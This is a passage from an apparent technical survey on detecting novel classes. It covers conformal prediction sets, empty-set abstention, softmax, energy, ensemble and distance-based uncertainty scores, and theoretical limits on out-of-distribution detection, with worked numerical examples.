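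Some software never returns an empty set. Angelopoulos and Bates present a popular variant, adaptive prediction sets, with a modification that always includes at least one label. Sadinle and colleagues offer two ways to eliminate empty sets: filling them with an ordinary classifier's answer, or gradually loosening the thresholds until none remain. Both methods make sense if every input belongs to a known class. But Sadinle and colleagues also note that empty sets can come from anomalies that fit none of the classes. For those inputs, either method replaces the correct response, an empty set, with a wrong label.

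### Empty sets on known classes

Inputs from known classes get empty sets too, and sometimes the constraint makes this unavoidable. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20 of 1,000 known inputs (2 percent) under a 95 percent constraint, and each set is either empty or contains only the classifier's first choice, as happens with the network ratio at this error rate. With coverage of 95 percent, about 50 sets miss the true label. At most 20 of these contain a wrong label, so at least 30 must be empty. Every empty set is a miss, so no more than 50 can be empty. Between about 3 and 5 percent of known inputs therefore get empty sets. If the share is 3 percent, the classifier's first choice was correct for all 30 of those inputs.

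Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for two classes. If ε is the allowed error rate, the error rate among single-label sets is (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets. In the example with 30 empty sets, this is (0.05 − 0.03)/0.97, or about 2.1 percent.

The minimum of 3 percent assumes that coverage does not rise far above the constraint. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) notes that when no scores tie, average coverage exceeds the constraint by at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.1 percentage points with 999 calibration examples. But vote shares often tie, since the scores of a five-tree forest, for example, can take only six values. If 90 percent of the calibration examples score at most 0.4 and 98 percent score at most 0.6, the threshold has to be 0.6, and coverage is about 98 percent. With an error rate of 2 percent,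 no sets then need to be empty.

Abstention on novel inputs has to be compared with this base rate. Suppose a predictor with ten known classes returns an empty set for 4 percent of novel inputs and one label for the rest. Its mean ambiguity score is −0.004. The negative score is not evidence that it has detected anything new, because the predictor in the example above abstains about as often on known inputs. The comparison requires measuring the share of empty sets on known test inputs at the same threshold.

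The base rate also changes with the classifier's accuracy. Under the same assumptions, a classifier that errs 0.5 percent of the time must return empty sets for at least 4.5 percent of known inputs, while one that errs 8 percent of the time need not return any. Boman observes that empty sets tend to be frequent only when the allowed error rate is higher than necessary, and proposes judging predictors only at allowed rates up to the classifier's own error rate. For a network with 76.15 percent accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that means rates up to 23.85 percent. This range is reasonable for known classes, but a test with novel classes should also include higher rates, because abstention is most common there.

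An astronomy experiment shows how much the constraint matters. In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the light spectra of seven classes of short-lived or variable objects, such as supernovae, and tested it on 289 spectra from 11 classes they had left out, scoring each label by one minus its softmax probability. With a 90 percent constraint, 77.5 percent of the novel spectra got exactly one label, compared with 89 percent of the known ones. At 95 percent, the mean set size was 1.82 for novel spectra and 1.37 for known ones, giving ambiguity scores of 0.14 and 0.06. Some of these larger sets contained two related types of supernova when the object was neither.

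At 80 percent coverage, 40 percent of the novel spectra got an empty set. The classifier was 86.6 percent accurate on known spectra, so at least 6.6 percent of their sets had to be empty if none had more than one label. At most about 20 percent of the known spectra could have empty sets at that coverage, so the predictor abstained at least twice as often on novel spectra as on known ones. However, 80 percent coverage lets one known set in five miss the true label, and 60 percent of the novel spectra still received at least one wrong label.

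### Other measures called ambiguity

Sadinle and colleagues define ambiguity as the expected number of labels in a set. When the number of classes is fixed, this ranks predictors in the same order as the mean ambiguity score. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) use the word differently in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*. For each of two classes, they learn a region of inputs that must contain all but a chosen share of that class, such as 5 percent. The classifier abstains where the regions overlap, and training minimises the "ambiguity risk", which is the probability that an input falls in the overlap.

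Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, also with two classes, accept only single-label sets. Their reject rate counts empty sets and two-label sets alike. For two known classes, the measures compare as follows:

| Sets returned | Mean ambiguity score | Mean set size | Ambiguity risk | Reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with one label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half empty, half with both labels | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
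| All with both labels | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All empty | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Of the four measures, only the reject rate separates a predictor that always commits to one label from the three that never do, but it does not show why a predictor rejects an input. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty set as novelty, but a forest that uses vote shares and a threshold of 0.3 also returns an empty set for an ordinary ambiguous input, such as one that splits its trees 55 to 45 between two known classes.

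The last row matters most for a novel class. An input outside both regions adds nothing to the ambiguity risk, and under Kalan and colleagues' convention, the classifier may assign it to class 0. If class 0 means "healthy" in a medical test, a patient with a disease unlike anything in the training data could be labeled healthy without adding to the measured ambiguity.

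## Other measures of uncertainty about an input

Instead of using prediction sets, a developer can have a classifier abstain when an uncertainty score passes a threshold. The score can be based on the classifier's output alone, the disagreement among several classifiers, or the input's distance from the training data. Depending on the formula, a high score can mean that the input lies between known classes or that it is unlike any of them, and only the second is direct evidence of a novel class.

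### Scores from the output

Three common scores use the class probabilities p₁ to p_K, where K is the number of known classes:

- For the maximum softmax probability, introduced earlier, a low value indicates uncertainty.
- The margin is the largest probability minus the second largest. A low value again indicates uncertainty.
- The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits. It is zero when one class has all the probability and log₂ K when all classes have equal shares, so a high value indicates uncertainty.

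These scores can rank inputs differently. Suppose a classifier gives one picture probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, and a second picture 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The maximum is 0.50 for both. The first picture is more uncertain by margin (0.02 versus 0.25), but the second is more uncertain by entropy (1.50 bits versus 1.12).

All three scores describe how the classifier divides probability among known classes, and an uncertain value means that the input falls between those classes. Using the scores to find novel classes requires the further assumption that the classifier will spread probability over all the known classes when given an input from an unseen one. Dhamija and colleagues identify this assumption as the basis of softmax thresholds.

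Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score mentioned earlier. For logits f₁ to f_K, the energy in its simplest form is

E = −ln(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K).

Energy is high when no known class has much evidence in its favour, which is closer to the input being unlike anything known. The table compares the scores for three pictures. The first two have the logits from the earlier softmax example.

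| Picture | Logits | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy (bits) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear husky | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | −4.17 |
| Faint resemblance to a husky | 1, −1, −2 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | −1.17 |
| Husky or Labrador | 4, 4, 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 1.14 | −4.72 |

The clear and faint pictures have the same softmax probabilities, but their energies differ by three because energy depends on the overall size of the logits. The ambiguous picture has the lowest energy because it has strong evidence for two known classes. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a similar distinction, in which two close scores at the top suggest ambiguity and a low top score suggests novelty.

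Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For the clear husky this is −4.17 + 4 = −0.17, and for the faint picture it is −1.17 + 1 = −0.17, so both get the same maximum probability despite their different energies. Known inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit than novel ones, so adding the two cancels part of the difference. In one of their examples, a photograph from CIFAR-10 and a picture of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

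They then tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six collections of unrelated inputs. Replacing the maximum softmax probability with energy reduced the average FPR@95 from 51.0 to 33.0 percent but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9 to 91.9 percent. Energy therefore helped mainly near the threshold that accepts 95 percent of known inputs. On a collection of textures, it made the ranking worse, and the AUROC fell from 88.5 to 85.2 percent.

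Liu and colleagues argue that energy should follow the density of the training data, because training lowers the energy of the training examples. However, the standard training loss depends only on the softmax probability of the correct label. Adding the same number to all the logits of a picture changes its energy but not its loss, so the loss does not determine the energy. A novel input can also get a large logit for a known class. If a fox gets logits of 6, 1 and 0, its energy is −6.01, lower than that of the clear husky.

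### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of classifiers trained for the same task, such as the trees of a random forest. Disagreement among its members can help separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the relation between inputs and labels, as in a coin toss, and more training examples will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the best classifier, and more examples can reduce it.

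Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, apply an established way of measuring the two to trees. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies. The epistemic part is the difference:

epistemic = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

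This difference is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, or how much one would learn about the predicted label from knowing which member made the prediction. It is high when the members make confident but conflicting predictions.

Each tree needs to supply probabilities instead of a single vote. Shaker and Hüllermeier take them from the training examples in the leaf that the input reaches, with a Laplace correction that adds one to the count of every class:

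probability of a class = (examples of that class in the leaf + 1) / (all examples in the leaf + K).

With two known classes, a leaf that holds eight huskies and no Labradors gives probabilities of 9/10 for husky and 1/10 for Labrador. A leaf that holds a single husky gives 2/3 and 1/3, so the correction keeps a tiny leaf from giving a class a probability of 1.

Suppose half the trees in a forest send an input to one kind of leaf and half to another. The table gives the number of huskies and Labradors in each kind of leaf, and the uncertainties in bits.

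| Input | Leaves in half the trees | Leaves in the other half | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed dog | 8 and 0 | 0 and 8 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous dog | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fox | 8 and 0 | 8 and 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The disputed and ambiguous dogs have the same total uncertainty, but only the disputed dog has any epistemic uncertainty. The fox has no epistemic uncertainty because every tree makes the same wrong prediction. Its total of 0.47 bits comes entirely from the Laplace correction, and an ordinary husky that reaches the same leaves gets the same value. If each leaf held 98 huskies, the total for both the fox and the husky would fall to 0.08 bits.

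Such agreement is plausible because all the trees learned from the same two classes, so many of them may split on features that a fox shares with huskies. A leaf's probabilities also depend only on the training examples in it, so they stay the same even if the new input is far from all of those examples.

High aleatoric uncertainty means that an input lies between known classes. High epistemic uncertainty means that classifiers consistent with the training data disagree on the input's label. This can happen when the input is unfamiliar, but also when it lies near a poorly sampled boundary between two known classes. Hendrickx and colleagues treat strong disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of ambiguity.

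Shaker and Hüllermeier give another measure, for two classes, that can find epistemic uncertainty within a single tree. In each leaf, the probability θ of "husky" could be any value from 0 to 1. The plausibility of each θ is the likelihood of the leaf's labels under θ, divided by the highest likelihood that any θ achieves. Each θ also gets a score for "husky", which is the smaller of its plausibility and husky's lead over Labrador, 2θ − 1. The support for "husky" is the highest score over all θ. The support for "Labrador" is computed the same way, but with the lead 1 − 2θ. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two supports, and aleatoric uncertainty is one minus the larger.

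For a leaf that holds one husky, the plausibility of θ is θ. The support for "Labrador" peaks where θ equals 1 − 2θ, at one third, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.33. With two huskies it is 0.17, and with eight it is about 0.004. A forest averages these values over its trees, so it can have epistemic uncertainty even when all the trees agree, if their leaves hold few training examples. But a fox that reaches leaves holding many huskies still gets a value near zero.

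Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect novel inputs at all. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the number of known examples grows, but collecting more examples of known classes does not make novel classes rarer. To show this, they trained the final layer of a network to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the uncertainty about that layer's parameters. As they added training data, detection of novel inputs got worse and approached the performance of a single network with fixed parameters.

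Their argument is strongest when enough known examples determine the classifier's output on every input, as they do for a single linear layer on fixed features. In a more flexible family, two classifiers can give the same outputs on every known input but different outputs for a fox. Whether an ensemble contains both depends on how its members were made. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) describes a method that makes small changes to a network's parameters and measures how much the predictions vary. This variation separates many novel inputs from known ones, but it may be too small to do so when a novel input closely resembles a known class.

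### Abstaining on epistemic uncertainty alone

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose a rule for abstaining only when the training data are insufficient. They define regret as the loss of the learned predictor minus the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true relation between inputs and labels. Their predictor abstains when the expected regret for an input exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. If the loss is the cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct label, the expected regret equals the mutual information above, which justifies using that measure to decide when to abstain.

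If every wrong label has a loss of 1 and every correct one a loss of 0, the expected regret simplifies to the average of the members' highest probabilities minus the highest probability in the average prediction. In the forest above, it is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the disputed dog, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the ambiguous dog and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for the fox. With a rejection cost of 0.1, the predictor abstains on the disputed dog and labels the other two animals.

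The classifier labels the ambiguous dog by design, since even the ideal predictor would be wrong half the time. Labelling the fox is a mistake, but regret doesn't count it because the ideal predictor must also choose from the known labels. Both are wrong about the fox, so the difference between their errors is zero.

Franc and Paplham tested the rule on simulated data, predicting a number from a noisy cubic curve. Over 3,000 trials for each size of training set, the rule had a lower average regret on accepted inputs than rules based on total or aleatoric uncertainty. With little data, it was nearly identical to the rule based on total uncertainty, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. The experiment supports the theory for scarce data, but it did not test novel classes, because the task did not involve classification.

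### Distances from the training data

A distance score measures more directly whether an input resembles the training data. For images, the distance is usually between feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a network computes just before its logits. The score can be the distance to the k-th nearest training example or the similarity to the centre of each class. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists both among the common scores. Using the tenth nearest neighbour instead of the nearest makes the score less sensitive to one odd training example.

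The distance itself and the ratio of two distances have different meanings, as these three pictures show:

| Distance to nearest husky | Distance to nearest Labrador | Smaller distance | Smaller divided by larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |

A high ratio means the picture is between known classes. If the smaller of the two distances is large, the picture is unlike anything known. The first and last pictures have the same ratio, which shows the weakness of the nearest-neighbour nonconformity score described earlier.

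Distances to class means usually take account of how widely the training examples spread in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector z to a class mean μ is

(z − μ) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)ᵀ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the spread of each feature and how the features vary together. The novelty score is the smallest such distance over all known classes. Suppose the husky mean is at (0, 0), and the two features are uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 1. An input at (4, 0) has a squared distance of 16/4 = 4, while one at (0, 4) has 16/1 = 16. Both are four units from the mean, but huskies rarely vary that much in the second feature. If husky is the nearest class in both cases, the input at (0, 4) gets the higher novelty score.

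A distance measure can detect an unfamiliar class only if the network's features distinguish it from the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues estimated how much of the detection error came from information missing from the features. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of known inputs from those of novel ones. No real detector could have this training data, yet the oracle still made errors on the harder collections. Even with the features of a very large network pretrained on internet images, it fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect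 AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. They call this error irreducible, but the test shows only what a linear boundary can achieve.

The rest of the error came partly from features irrelevant to the novel class. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the novel inputs to choose those directions, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

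In a random forest, the similarity of two inputs can be measured by their proximity, the fraction of trees in which they reach the same leaf. If a new picture and a training picture of a husky share a leaf in 45 of 100 trees, their proximity is 0.45. One minus the input's highest proximity to any training example can serve as a novelty score. If the husky is the closest match, the score is 0.55. A high score means that no single training example shares a leaf with the input in most of the trees.

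However, an input can be far from a training example and still have high proximity to it. Suppose the only measurement is height, and the tallest dog in the training data is 80 centimetres. The trees place their splits between heights that occur in the data, so none lies above 80. A 160-centimetre horse follows the same branches as that dog in every tree, so their proximity is 1. With many measurements, an unusual combination of values can still separate a novel input from every training example, and some open-set methods for forests rely on this.

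### A measure built from boundaries and convex hulls

Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, combines nearness to other classes with distance from the training data. The reason for combining them is a proof that a network's softmax confidence can be low only near a decision boundary, a surface in feature space where the predicted class changes. For an input at least δ from every boundary, the maximum softmax probability is at least

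e^(δρ) / (e^(δρ) + K − 1),

where ρ is a number computed from the weights of the final layer. For one CIFAR-10 network, ρ is 0.876. Every input at least 5.07 from a boundary then has a confidence of at least 90 percent, whether or not it lies near any training data. Training examples occupy a region about 10 units across in this network's feature space, which is about 110 units across. Much of the remaining space can therefore produce confident predictions with no training examples nearby.

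The measure uses the convex hull of each class, the smallest region without dents that contains all of its training examples. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Yousefzadeh computes four quantities in feature space:

- h, the distance to the nearest class hull;
- g, the distance to the nearest training example, which can reveal a gap inside a hull;
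- b, the distance to the nearest decision boundary;
- c, the difference between the distances to the two nearest class hulls.

The ambiguity measure is

((h + ε)(g + ε) / (b × c))^α,

where ε is a small positive number and α adjusts the scale. A simpler version, ((h + ε) / b)^α, uses only the nearest hull and the nearest boundary. Neither version is related to the ambiguity score for prediction sets. With ε = 0.01 and α = 1, four invented inputs give these values:

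| Input | h | g | b | c | Full measure | Simple version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training husky | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 0.000002 | 0.002 |
| New husky | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 9 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| Dog between two breeds | 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 61 | 10 |
| Novel animal | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

An input can get a high value because it lies between known classes or because it is unlike any of them, and a user has to look at the four distances to tell which. Being unlike the known classes can also lower the value. As a novel input moves farther from a hull, away from the boundary, h and b grow together, so the simple version approaches 1 instead of rising without limit. The dog between two breeds can score much higher than any such input.

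Yousefzadeh suggests choosing the threshold that best separates correct from incorrect predictions on a validation set, or the one that best identifies failures from earlier use. Without such data, the threshold can be the 99th percentile of the measure on the training examples. This fallback is risky because training examples have h = 0 by definition, and g = 0 if each counts as its own nearest neighbour, so their values tend to be lower than those of new inputs from the same classes. Suppose the training example at the 99th percentile lies 0.5 from a boundary. The simple version then gives a threshold of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the classifier abstains on the new husky, which scores 0.10. Calibration examples would avoid the problem because they are not used to build the hulls.

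In a large ImageNet network, computing the distance to a hull takes about 100 milliseconds and the distance to a boundary about 50, so the method is practical for some uses. Yousefzadeh claims that the measure catches many unfamiliar inputs, but the paper's results section contains only a placeholder, so its ability to detect novel classes is undocumented. Li and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs also suggests a limit, because members of a novel class can fall inside a known class's hull if the two classes have the same features.

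### Uncertain inputs and unknown inputs

Boult and colleagues write in their survey *Learning and the Unknown* that "uncertain is not unknown" and that "unknowns need not appear to be uncertain". A threshold on uncertainty can therefore fail by rejecting known inputs or accepting novel ones.

Li and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet can be uncertain about known classes and confident about novel ones. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so more than one label is correct. The networks were much more uncertain about these photographs than about other known ones, and scores based on the logits separated them from the novel classes of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about known objects, and the same scores performed near chance on them. Across 14 networks and several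 test collections, the average FPR@95 of such scores, including energy, was above 60 percent.

Uncertainty still ranks many novel inputs usefully, even though it measures something other than novelty. A novel object often has only some of the features of any known class, so its largest probability tends to be lower. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum softmax probability remains highly competitive with newer scores on standard benchmarks. The document audit by Larson and Leach gives stronger support. In its comparison of new pages, where the look of old scans could not help detection, the maximum softmax probability of LayoutLMv3 retrained on corrected labels had an AUROC of 0.924.

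Such a ranking can help an archivist who has time to check only the most suspicious pages. It is a weaker basis for automatic abstention, because the CIFAR-10 classifier that Liu and colleagues tested still accepted about half of the unrelated inputs when it used softmax scores, despite its high AUROC. These results are consistent with both sides of the argument, since uncertainty and novelty often occur together but the softmax formula does not require them to.

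A developer working with medical images might want more than one score. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports that feature-based scores were better than confidence scores at finding images with unfamiliar artefacts, partly because the artefacts did not consistently make the network less confident. Confidence scores were better at finding images that the network had misclassified. Li and colleagues found that adding a feature-based score (Mahalanobis) to a confidence score (softmax) helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on photographs of plants and animals.

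## What theory predicts for a class never seen

Conformal prediction has a guarantee that the scores in the previous section lack. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, lists several threats to a classifier's competence. An input may lie near a decision boundary, in a region with noisy labels or in a region with little training data, or it may belong to a class that was absent from training. The guarantee allows for the first three, at least on average, because such inputs occur about as often among the calibration examples as among the test inputs. It does not cover the fourth, because a class absent from the labelled data never occurs among the calibration examples.

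### Why a withheld class breaks the guarantee

The 95 percent guarantee requires that the true label's score for a new picture is equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. Withholding huskies violates this requirement, because the test pictures include huskies and the calibration examples do not. Swapping a test husky with a calibration Labrador would produce a calibration set that the design rules out, so the two orders have different probabilities and the data are not exchangeable. The classifier also has no output for "husky", so the true label has no score to rank. Coverage on huskies is therefore zero for any such classifier.

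The guarantee still holds for the other breeds, as long as their calibration and test pictures come from the same random split. If a fifth of the test pictures show huskies and coverage on the rest is 95 percent, overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent.

New labels can also appear when the data are exchangeable. Each specimen that a biologist draws at random from a stream comes from the same population, but the first few hundred are unlikely to include every rare species. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* analyses this case. Let α be the allowed error rate, n the number of labelled examples, and P(new) the probability that the next label is not among them. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, if the data are exchangeable and no scores tie,

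1 − α − P(new) ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + min{1/(n + 1), α − P(new)}.

The lower bound comes from considering a predictor that could also score labels nobody has recorded yet. It would miss the true label with probability at most α. Deleting the unrecorded labels from its prediction sets adds a miss only when the true label is new, so coverage is at least 1 − α − P(new). The upper bound is 1 − P(new) because a new label is always a miss.

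The paper's example uses the Dirichlet process, a model with infinitely many possible labels. After n examples, the next label is new with probability θ/(θ + n), where a larger θ means more variety. If θ and n are both 100, half of the next labels are new, and coverage is at most 0.5 against a target of 0.9. With the same θ, it would take 900 examples to raise this ceiling to 0.9. (The paper's remedy estimates the chance of a new label from the number of labels that have occurred only once.)

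The theorem bounds the error rate but does not determine which set a novel input receives. Suppose three predictors return the same sets for known inputs. For novel inputs, the first returns the empty set, the second a single known label, and the third all ten known labels. All three have the same coverage, because none of these sets contains the true class. However, their ambiguity scores on novel inputs are −0.11, 0 and 1, and only the first predictor abstains. Predicting the response requires knowing the nonconformity score and the classifier's output for the novel input.

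### When a prediction set can be empty

The conditions in this part follow from the definitions of the scores alone. A set is empty when every label scores above the calibration threshold, t. With the network ratio, the lowest score is the second-largest output divided by the largest. This ratio is at most 1, so a network with t at 1 or more can never abstain.

With 999 calibration examples and a 95 percent constraint, t is the 950th lowest score. If the network mislabels 50 of the examples, only the 949 correct ones score below 1, so t is at least 1 and abstention is impossible. If it mislabels 49, t is the highest score among the 950 correctly labelled examples, which is below 1. Abstention is then possible but rare, because t is probably close to 1 and only inputs on which two classes nearly tie get an empty set. If each class has its own threshold, an input that the network labels "husky"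 cannot get an empty set when the threshold for "husky" is 1 or more.

A random forest that uses vote shares has no such cutoff and abstains whenever its top vote share is below 1 − t. The table shows both rules applied to the same three outputs of a classifier with ten known classes, to isolate the effect of the score.

| Two largest outputs | One minus the share, t = 0.6 | Network ratio, t = 0.5 | Network ratio, t = 1.2 |
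|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.05 | One label | One label | One label |
| 0.50 and 0.48 | Two labels | Empty | Two labels |
| 0.35 and 0.25, the rest spread thinly | Empty | Empty | One label |

Under a 95 percent constraint, a ratio threshold of 0.5 requires an error rate below about 5 percent, and a threshold of 1.2 requires a higher error rate. For a novel class, a developer might hope to see the output in the last row, with votes or probability spread over many classes. Thresholding the ratio at t = 1.2 turns that output into a single label that looks like a confident answer.

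This makes it difficult to compare forests with networks when each uses its own score. A forest with vote shares may abstain more often than a network with the ratio because their scores or their error rates on known classes differ, even if both models respond to novel inputs in the same way. Using one minus the largest share for both would remove the difference in scores, but the experimenter would still need to compare abstention on known and novel inputs because the thresholds would differ.

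Whether a network can abstain also depends on which class is withheld. Suppose a network misclassifies 7 percent of pictures from known classes, mostly because it confuses Labradors with retrievers. Withholding the retriever may reduce the error to 3 percent, which makes empty sets possible. Withholding the dachshund leaves the error above 5 percent, so the network cannot abstain on any dachshund, even one that looks little like the other breeds.

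### Beyond the edge of the training data

A classifier's output for a novel input depends on how the model extends its function to places without training examples. *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (Dey, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes forests and many neural networks as dividing the input space into flat-sided regions, called polytopes, and applying a simple function in each. In a decision tree, the regions are the leaves and the function is a constant. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the function is linear plus a constant. The regions at the edge of the training data extend outward without limit.

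As an input moves outward in a straight line, it crosses a finite number of a forest's splits and then stays in the same leaf of every tree, which is why the 160-centimetre horse in the earlier example reached the same leaves as the tallest dog. Beyond the last split, the vote shares are constant. If 95 percent of the trees vote "husky" in those leaves, the forest stays 95 percent confident at any distance. If the trees disagree there, the forest may abstain on everything farther out.

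A ReLU network can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that an input multiplied by an increasing factor eventually enters a region where the logits are linear functions of the input, and never leaves it. Each logit then changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have the same rate, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the largest softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same linear part in any region.

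Suppose a two-class network gives "husky" and "Labrador" equal logits at the edge of the data. Beyond that edge, the husky logit rises by 1 per unit of distance and the Labrador logit by 0.5. The probability of "husky" is 0.73 after two units, 0.993 after ten and 0.99995 after 20. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, only slows this increase.

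This implies that, far enough from the training data, a network's prediction set contains exactly one label for any positive threshold, because the ratio score of its first choice approaches 0 while the scores of all other labels grow without limit. A score of one minus the softmax probability gives the same result for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. A forest instead returns the same set as in its outermost leaves, and that set may be empty. The theorem does not determine how the energy score behaves. If all the logits fall with distance, energy rises and can flag the input as unfamiliar, but if the largest logit rises, energy falls and the classifier accepts the input.

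Not all classifiers become more confident as the input moves away from the training data. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K when the input is far from every training example. The network's logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink towards zero as the input moves away from each example, so far from all of them every logit is close to zero. For ReLU networks, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) presents an extra class that provably dominates the original ones far from the data.

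These results apply better to inputs far from the training data than to a withheld class. Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be from the training data, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem also guarantees high confidence only beyond some distance, which it does not specify. A withheld husky has the same range of sizes and colours as the other dogs, so it probably falls inside the region that the known breeds surround. Dey and colleagues note that this region includes polytopes with no training examples, where the model interpolates between known examples. The functions at the outer edge do not affect the output there.

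### A withheld class among the known ones

The familiarity hypothesis offers a prediction for this inner region. Under it, a standard image classifier detects novel objects mainly because they lack the features of known classes, and only slightly because they have features of their own. The network has learned to detect the features that distinguish its known classes, and a novel object tends to activate fewer of them, so its largest logit is lower.

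Suppose a dog-breed classifier adds 2 to its husky logit for pointed ears, 1.5 for a long muzzle, 1.5 for thick fur and 1 for a mask-like face pattern, and abstains when its largest logit is below 4. The other breeds' logits are always lower than the husky logit.

| Picture | Features detected | Husky logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | All four | 6 | "Husky" |
| Cat | Ears | 2 | Abstains |
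| Fox | Ears, muzzle, fur | 5 | "Husky" |
| Husky half hidden by a fence | Fur, face pattern | 2.5 | Abstains |
| Husky beside a cat | All four | 6 | "Husky" |

The classifier correctly abstains on the cat, but only because the cat lacks a husky-like muzzle and coat. It accepts the fox, rejects the hidden husky and ignores the cat in the last picture. A low logit is evidence that features are missing, which can happen for reasons other than the class being new.

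Three experiments support the hypothesis. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, pictures of those classes activated an average of about ten features above a chosen level, while pictures of the four withheld classes activated about six. In a second experiment, blurring the objects in pictures of known classes removed familiar features without making the objects new. The AUROC for separating known from novel pictures fell from 0.671 to 0.540. In a third, adding 80 other classes to the training of a classifier for ten known classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, although the score still used only the ten original logits. The additional classes presumably gave the network more specific features, which novel objects were less likely to activate.

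The hypothesis therefore predicts partial success on withheld classes, with the worst results on those that share the most features with a known class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers confidently mistake novel categories for similar known ones. Someone could also try to hide a novel object by adding familiar features to the picture. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) studies such manipulation and treats the maximum softmax probability as a familiarity score.

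### Limits on every method

The results so far concern particular scores and models. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which novel inputs matter. For example, a detector that ranks inputs by strangeness will have an AUROC below 0.5 if the novel class consists of the inputs it ranks as least strange.

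Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask which assumptions are enough to make detection learnable. In their framework, the training data come only from known classes, and the algorithm chooses one rule from a fixed family. The rule's risk is its average loss on a mixture of known and novel inputs. Detection is learnable if this risk approaches the lowest in the family as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of known and novel distributions under consideration.

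Detection is not learnable if known and novel inputs can overlap, except with trivial families of rules. In the extreme case, the two are indistinguishable. The best rule then accepts everything if 10 percent of test inputs are novel and rejects everything if 90 percent are, with an error rate of 10 percent in each case. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing differently, and in at least one of them it errs half the time or more.

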